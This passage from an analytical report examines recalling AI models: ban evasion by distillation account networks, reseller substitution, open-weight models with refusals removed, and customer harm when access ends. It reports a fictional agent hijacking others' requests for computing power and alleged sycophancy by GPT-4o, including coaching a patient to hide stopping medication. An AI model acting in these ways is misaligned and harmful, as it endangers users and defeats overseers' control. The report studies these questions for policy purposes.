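| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so losing any one made little difference. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic investigated the three companies itself, and it has an interest in presenting the problem as large because it competes with them and campaigns for export controls on China. It gives fairly specific grounds for its accusations, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It does not give the number of accounts it banned or the share of banned users who returned, so nobody can calculate r from its figures. Still, r was evidently close to 1 for well-funded organisations that bought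 access in bulk while the campaigns lasted.

To shrink such a network, a provider has to close accounts faster than the network opens them. Suppose a network has 20,000 accounts and opens 500 new ones a day. If the provider bans 500 a day, the network never shrinks, even as the total number of bans grows. At 1,000 bans a day, the network would lose all its accounts in 40 days. Making new accounts harder to open, for instance with stricter checks at registration, can achieve the same result with fewer bans. Anthropic has tightened verification for the kinds of account that the resellers abused most, such as education and startup accounts.

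The campaigns also show how the third condition can fail. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but closing the accounts could not take back the answers MiniMax already had.

Unofficial resellers also serve ordinary customers, some of whom may not get what they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer official models without regional limits. The researchers compared three of them with the official APIs and found widespread differences in behaviour. At some endpoints, characteristic patterns in the answers suggested that the reseller was not running the model it advertised.

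A banned user who turns to a reseller may therefore get a substitute model without knowing it. In the invented example of the rare capability, 20% of users regained access. If half of them had bought a model only a tenth as useful, remaining harm would be 15% instead of 24%. An audit of three resellers cannot show how common such deception is across the market. It is also unclear whether FoloToy's bear really ran on GPT-5.1, as the company advertised after OpenAI had revoked its access.

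### Open-weight models as substitutes

A downloaded model is the hardest substitute to remove, because its developer cannot recall released weights. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. An ability that only closed models have may therefore become downloadable within months, unless the developers of open-weight models remove it before release or stop publishing their weights.

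If open-weight models will soon match a closed model, recalling it early is more valuable than recalling it late. For example, if they will match it six months after its launch, a recall on the third day removes the dangerous ability from circulation for almost all of those six months. A recall after five months of testing and argument removes it for only one month.

However, an average gap of some months is a poor guide to any particular harm. Anthropic found that other models, including small and old ones, could reproduce the exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. For that task, u was close to 1 on the day of the suspension, so cutting access could have achieved very little. For the hardest hacking tasks, which perhaps only a Mythos-class model could do, u may have been close to 0.

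The gap between a recalled model and the weaker ones still available matters most where a small improvement in ability decides whether an attack succeeds. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software is one example. Designing a pathogen may be another, since a weaker model can make errors that a novice would not notice. The gap matters much less for scam messages and propaganda, because older models already write fluent text in many languages, and slightly better writing will not deceive many more people.

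Sexualised images are an exception. People have been able to download capable image generators since 2022, so u is high. Yet the abuse surged when Grok began offering such images on a large social network. Industry watchdogs told Bloomberg that Grok had brought the abuse from "the darker corners of the internet" to a mainstream platform. Most of Grok's users had evidently not sought out other generators for this purpose before. When s is low, cutting access can prevent a good deal of harm even if an excellent substitute exists.

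Relative usefulness also depends on what a model refuses. A criminal may get more from a weaker model that always complies than from a stronger one that usually refuses. Suppose a closed model helps with 5% of harmful requests, while a downloaded model, whose users have trained away its refusals, helps with all of them but only 30% as well. Over many requests, the downloaded model is six times as useful to the criminal (0.30 divided by 0.05). Banning the criminal from the closed model could then make matters worse. A well-informed criminal would already have switched, so the danger comes mainly from people who learn about the alternative only because they were banned and went looking for one. Anthropic adds that models competitors secretly train on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

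A banned user's easiest substitute is often another hosted model. In some of the distillation cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, so a ban by Anthropic alone would have left those actors with the other services. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to inform industry partners of an incident, and to involve outsiders more heavily when it is severe and likely to recur in other companies' models. If several providers act together, a banned user has fewer models to switch to, and the best one still available may be worse.

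Sharing records would also let providers check whether cutting off access had worked. The company that bans a group can estimate r by looking for signs that the group has returned. Its competitors can report whether the group has appeared on their services, which gives part of s, though nobody would see users who moved to downloaded models. Testers can estimate u by giving the substitute the same harmful tasks. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, but no company has yet published this kind of follow-up to a ban.

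### Why a leaky cut can still be worthwhile

Cutting off access can gain time even if many users eventually get around it. A Mythos-class model can reportedly exploit a new software flaw within hours, so a hospital that takes ten days to install a fix is exposed to an attacker who has the model. The hospital may be safe if the attacker loses access during that time. An 18-day suspension, like that of Fable 5, could protect the hospital against a flaw that became public on the first day.

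The delay helps because the hospital uses it to repair its software. If nobody improves any defence in the meantime, a delay only postpones the harm. That still has some value, since the attacker may be arrested or lose interest, but much less than a delay in which the flaw is repaired. A developer that recalls a model over a hacking risk should therefore also tell the companies whose software is at risk, so that they can use the delay to repair it.

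Small obstacles also deter people who are not very committed. Someone who asks a chatbot for an abusive picture on a whim may well stop if they have to enter credit card details. Grok's subscription requirement of 9 January was such an obstacle, but its effect can't be measured separately because the free app remained open and X added stronger restrictions five days later.

The people who give up after losing access may be the ones who did the least damage. Suppose 100 people misuse a model, 95 of them casually and 5 skillfully. After a cut, 5 of the casual users and 4 of the skilled ones get back in. The provider could report keeping out 91% of the offenders. If all 100 had done equal harm, the cut would also have stopped 91% of the harm, assuming the people kept out did not turn to substitutes. But if the skilled five had caused 80% of the harm, about 65% of it would continue. Widespread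 casual abuse, as on Grok, is closer to the first case, and the distillation campaigns are closer to the second.

Skilled users also lose something when they have to fall back on a weaker model. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that it wasn't content with the older Claude or a competitor's model. Quality mattered a great deal to MiniMax because it was buying answers to train its own model. A scammer would lose less by falling back on last year's model.

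### Losing sight of a watched user

A hosted service can keep records of requests and answers, which investigators can use to identify an offender or warn a victim. If a provider bans someone and that person moves to a downloaded model on a private computer, the provider can no longer see what they do.

MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, so Anthropic could observe the whole process, from the collection of answers to the launch of the finished model. It learned what MiniMax was trying to copy and how quickly the company reacted to a new release. Anthropic would have missed most of this if it had shut MiniMax out completely at the first sign of the campaign. But any account it left open to watch MiniMax would also have given the company more answers.

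Whether a provider should keep watching a harmful user or cut off access depends partly on how much harm the cutoff would prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user will do 100 units of harm over a year if nobody intervenes. The provider can cut access at once or watch for two weeks first. During those two weeks, the user does about 4 units of harm, and the provider has a 10% chance of learning enough for the police to stop the user for good. If it doesn't learn enough, it cuts access.

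| | Harm after an immediate cut | Average harm after two weeks of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Common capability (88% remains after a cut) | 88 | about 80 |
| Rare capability (24% remains after a cut) | 24 | about 25 |

Watching the user is better for the common capability, because a ban would achieve little. For the rare capability, the two choices are nearly equal on average, but the provider shouldn't rely on the average if the user might build a weapon during those two weeks. It should then cut access at once and give investigators the records it already has.

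This reasoning depends on somebody acting on what the provider sees. If the police have no time for the case, or the offender lives in a country that will not cooperate, the provider has allowed two more weeks of harm with no benefit. The provider may also learn little by watching. Some customers' contracts prevent it from keeping their content, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that advanced attackers may evade ordinary monitoring.

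A provider can sometimes keep a suspect connected but make the model less useful to them, by lowering their rate limit or sending risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training a competing model without making them worse for legitimate customers. This approach leaves the records intact and gives the suspect less reason to leave, at least until they notice. It can also harm anyone the provider suspects by mistake. A security engineer who unknowingly receives weaker answers may rely on them and leave a flaw unfixed, whereas after an open ban they could appeal or use another model.

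## What a shutdown costs those who depend on the system

A security engineer who unknowingly gets weaker answers suffers for somebody else's misuse. Withdrawing a whole model harms every legitimate customer, and how much depends largely on how long they have been building on it.

### How dependence builds up

A company that builds on a hosted model writes the model's name into its software. Changing the name later is quick if the company knows everywhere it appears. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises businesses to list every workflow that relies on a fixed model name and to ask suppliers which models their products contain. A clinic that has never bought access to a model may still depend on one through its note-taking software.

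Prompts, the instructions a company sends with each request, are harder to move. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims, and its payment software accepts only "pay" or "refer" as an answer. Staff adjust the prompt for weeks until one version of the model gets 98 of 100 test claims right. A different model, even a better one, may add a polite explanation that the payment software cannot read, or refer twice as many claims. The insurer has to repeat its tests before it can switch. An agent needs more testing, because models also differ in how they use tools and when they stop to ask for permission.

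People adapt as well. They learn which requests a model handles well, and some come to treat it as a friend.

O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. If Calder's customers build 50 products a week on a new version, a withdrawal after three days affects about 21 products, and a withdrawal after a year affects 2,600. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 did limited damage partly because the model was only three days old. Forrester's analysts thought it was unlikely to affect businesses substantially, because most had tested the model but not yet built it into their products. They did not support this with a survey, but it is plausible for such a new model.

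By the time a model is a year old, a more capable successor has usually appeared. This gives customers something to move to, but they still have to retest.

### What breaks when access ends without notice

If a request returns an error, the customer can at least tell that something is wrong, but what happens next depends on the customer's software. A forum that uses a model to screen messages for threats must either hold all new messages until the model is available again or publish them unscreened. If nobody chose between these in advance, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to write the error handling.

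Replacement by a weaker model can be worse than an outage, because nothing appears to be broken. If the insurer's fallback model gets 93% of claims right instead of 98%, and the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, wrong decisions rise from 20 a day to 70, and the payment software accepts them all. Some replacements do fail visibly. O'Brien and colleagues note that when the substitute can take in less text at once, prompts above its limit stop working.

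An agent that loses access to its model halfway through a change can leave things worse than before it started. For example, an agent moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database might stop after 6,000, leaving neither database complete. Starting over might create duplicates. Programmers have long dealt with interrupted jobs by grouping changes so that either all take effect or all are undone, and by recording progress so that a person or another program can finish. Agents need the same precautions. A provider could also let running jobs finish, unless the agents themselves are the danger.

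O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. They list the makers of mental health and cybersecurity apps among those a developer should contact first. The danger depends on whether the customer can still work without the model. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but an emergency call centre that has replaced its night interpreters with a model can't rehire them within the hour.

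### Studies of work without a chatbot

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT came without warning, so it is useful evidence on sudden loss of access. *Beyond Code* found that GitHub users' productivity fell overall. Among novices, defined by their time on the platform, it fell by 15.2%, while that of intermediate and advanced users did not change significantly. An earlier, larger study by Kreitmeir and Raschky found instead that less experienced programmers became more productive. The studies define beginners differently, as Kreitmeir and Raschky counted everyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, and their result covers only the first few days of the block. Still, because the findings conflict, nobody can yet say with confidence whether beginners suffer most.

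*Beyond Code* also reports that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended. But no group's productivity in those weeks differed significantly from its level before the block, so the finding is weak evidence of lasting damage.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without any language model for four working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, making 200 entries in all, and then gave interviews of about an hour.

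Tasks took longer than the participants had expected. Some worked overtime, and others put tasks off or dropped them. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A junior developer who had long relied on copied code described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". But participants also understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt more strongly that the results were their own. Two found other people more helpful than the chatbot.

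The study had ten participants, no comparison group and no measure of output, so it shows how losing a model disrupts work but not how much work people lose. Colleagues chose heavy users, who probably suffered more than an average worker would. The participants also gave up every language model, whereas someone who loses a single recalled model can usually switch to another. But they knew the dates in advance, and one student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. A recall could well come in such a week.

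### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, as each account received the new model, removed GPT-4o and seven other older models from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that there was no transition period. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

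Users protested at once. Some complained of broken workflows, and others said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, VentureBeat reported. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on for their work.

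One of OpenAI's aims with GPT-5 was to spare users a confusing menu of models, and it had not presented the removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure. But Willison quotes a post from the previous week in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. About a day of protest led OpenAI to promise to bring the model back despite this known safety weakness.

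*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and one creative professional called its loss "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Posts about losing the freedom to choose a model were more likely to demand rights for users. Lai concluded that taking away the choice had been a key catalyst of the protest, but the data show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together.

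Some Japanese users were also attached to the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, includes one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked for the earlier model back.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by theme and reason. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 11% personalised help or a shared history of working together. Only 2% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch.

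These figures describe committed supporters. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. People who needed GPT-4o mainly for work may have moved to the API or to a competitor without posting about it, so both studies may underestimate how much people depended on the model for work.

### The retirement in 2026

In September 2025 OpenAI tried a narrower restriction. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, ChatGPT could switch to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. This kept GPT-4o available for ordinary requests but removed it from some of the riskiest ones. The switching also angered some users who valued GPT-4o for those conversations. About 8% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about this kind of intervention.

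OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It said that it had improved the personality and creative abilities of newer models in response to the protest, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the dependence because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

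OpenAI withdrew the model in stages. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in their custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept some API access, but Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, and that the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. Someone who moved to the API to keep a familiar companion could therefore find that it behaved differently.

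People protested despite the notice and the staged retirement. Posts reached their highest level of the period around the retirement date, but this time OpenAI did not give in.

### The lawsuits over the same model

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others were suing OpenAI over it. Seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had designed the model's memory, simulated empathy and agreeableness to create emotional reliance (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). In December, Fortune (2025) reported on another suit, which alleges that GPT-4o worsened the condition of Soelberg, a mentally unstable man, and pushed him to kill his mother and then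 himself.

Lawsuits continued after the retirement. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a case brought by the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy. They allege that before she died, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over the safety of its products more generally, citing the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company manipulated users (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These are allegations, and a handful of cases cannot show how often the model caused harm among hundreds of millions of users.

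The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, presents the retirement of GPT-4o as a response to eight lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the lawsuits, but the omission is weak evidence for or against that explanation, because a company defending itself in court has a reason not to describe a retirement as a safety measure.

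Users wanted GPT-4o's warmth and agreeableness back, but the plaintiffs suing over the model blame much the same traits. According to his family's lawsuit, Austin Gordon had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. Futurism reports that when GPT-4o came back, he told the chatbot he was relieved. If his family is right about the model, removing it interrupted a harmful relationship that resumed when the model returned.

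Protest is therefore a poor measure of whether a model should stay available. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. But many protesters had simply lost a useful tool, and even those who had formed an unhealthy attachment might be worse off if they lost access overnight. A developer could reduce that risk by warning users, directing them to human help and immediately rerouting the most dangerous conversations, while keeping the rest of the service open for a short time.

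### Defences and what they cost in safety

The most useful defence is a fallback that the customer has already tested. Forrester recommends software that can send work to several providers' models, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure. A person can also serve as the fallback, but only if they keep in practice, since someone like the developer in Oh and colleagues' study who could no longer find bugs would be a poor substitute for a coding model.

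Fallbacks weaken a recall when criminals can use them too. A fraudster with the same routing software can switch to another company's model within seconds. A fallback model may also share the fault that caused the recall, so the customer should test it for safety as well as accuracy.

Many service agreements require a system to be available for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, so that developers are not pressured to restore a dangerous model to avoid a penalty. They also suggest refunds or credits, with the amounts settled before release. But excusing the developer does not keep the customer's service running, and refunds that are too generous could discourage the developer from shutting down a dangerous model.

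Exemptions for vetted critical users protect those who would suffer most from a shutdown, but misuse can continue through the exempt accounts. Suppose Calder exempts 40 of its 2,000 customers. If misuse is spread evenly across customers, 2% of it continues. If a tenth of the other 98% also moves to exempt accounts, for example through stolen passwords, the total rises to about 12%. Calder can limit this by narrowing the exemption, for example by blocking code-writing for an emergency call centre that needs only translation.

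An exemption is also dangerous for the exempt customer when the model is faulty, because a wrong answer may do an essential service more harm than no answer. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, an agent hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and users start getting answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit shuts out everyone except a small group of essential users, who continue to get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests until the security team shuts the model down completely.

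Cutting off access in stages gives people time to adapt, but it also prolongs exposure to the problem that prompted the recall. Two weeks' notice, like that given for GPT-4o, suits an ordinary retirement. If the reason is a jailbreak, attackers can learn from an advance notice how long they have left to use it. In that case, if the developer can separate the dangerous function from the rest of the system, it should block that function for everyone at once and withdraw the rest in stages.

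A clear notice when access is cut compromises safety less than any of these measures. In it, the provider should name the affected model, say whether a replacement has taken over and recommend what to do with unfinished work, but it can leave out how the jailbreak works. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first, which requires a list of them. Forrester adds that a government order may prohibit a provider from warning customers, so customers should not rely on a warning.

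### Why a developer may hesitate

A developer that withdraws a model loses income during the shutdown and may also face claims from customers, damage its reputation and lose customers permanently. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a cautious company would bear these losses while a less cautious competitor gained its customers. The reaction to GPT-4o's removal supports this concern, since people cancelled subscriptions even though OpenAI had immediately offered them a newer model. Good fallbacks increase the risk for the developer, because customers who can switch to a competitor in an emergency can also stay there.

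Suppose Calder estimates a 10% chance that version 3.2 will cause $1 billion of harm, of which Calder would have to pay $200 million. Its expected liability is $20 million. Withdrawing the model would cost Calder $20 million in sales and another $30 million from customers who never return, so Calder does better financially by leaving the model up. The public would do better if Calder withdrew it, because the expected harm is $100 million and withdrawal would cost at most $75 million, counting Calder's $50 million in losses and $25 million of disruption to customers. The actual total would be lower, because customers who leave Calder would pay a competitor instead.

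O'Brien and colleagues suggest shared standards, regulation and financial incentives. With invented strengths for each, they would change Calder's calculation as follows:

| Remedy | Calder's cost of withdrawing | Its expected liability if it does not | Does Calder withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $20 million | No |
| Competitors with the same flaw also withdraw, so fewer customers leave | $25 million | $20 million | No |
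| Calder must pay for all the harm | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |
| A shared fund covers 70% of the cost of withdrawing | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |

A shared standard would give companies a common rule for when they must shut down a model. It would not keep customers from leaving when only one company's model has the flaw, because the other companies could rightly keep theirs running. A voluntary standard also depends on companies following it when doing so is most expensive.

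Regulation can bind reluctant companies as well as cautious ones. O'Brien and colleagues mention liability and penalties for a company that fails to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. A company liable only for dangers it knows about may avoid looking for them, so the law should also require monitoring. Liability works badly for the largest catastrophes because the damages would exceed what any company could pay. A national law does not bind competitors abroad unless they sell in that country, which is why O'Brien and colleagues think an international regime may be necessary.

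The shared fund resembles the protection and indemnity clubs of the shipping industry, whose members cover one another's large losses. It would help most with suspensions that turn out to have been unnecessary, since a company would be more willing to act on a weak warning if others shared the cost. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fund would need rules against free riders. Like insurance, it could also make companies less careful before release, unless each still paid a substantial share of its own losses. Shipowners rarely all suffer large losses at once, but only a few companies develop frontier models, and their models can share the same weaknesses. A single new jailbreak could force most of the fund's members to withdraw their models in the same week, when none of them could afford to pay the others.

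Subsidies for better shutdown systems would be easier to introduce, but they pay for building the switch, whereas Calder's problem is the cost of using it. A legal duty to withdraw that applies to every company in the market addresses that problem more directly. The fund would be a useful addition when the evidence is too weak to trigger the duty but strong enough to worry the developer.
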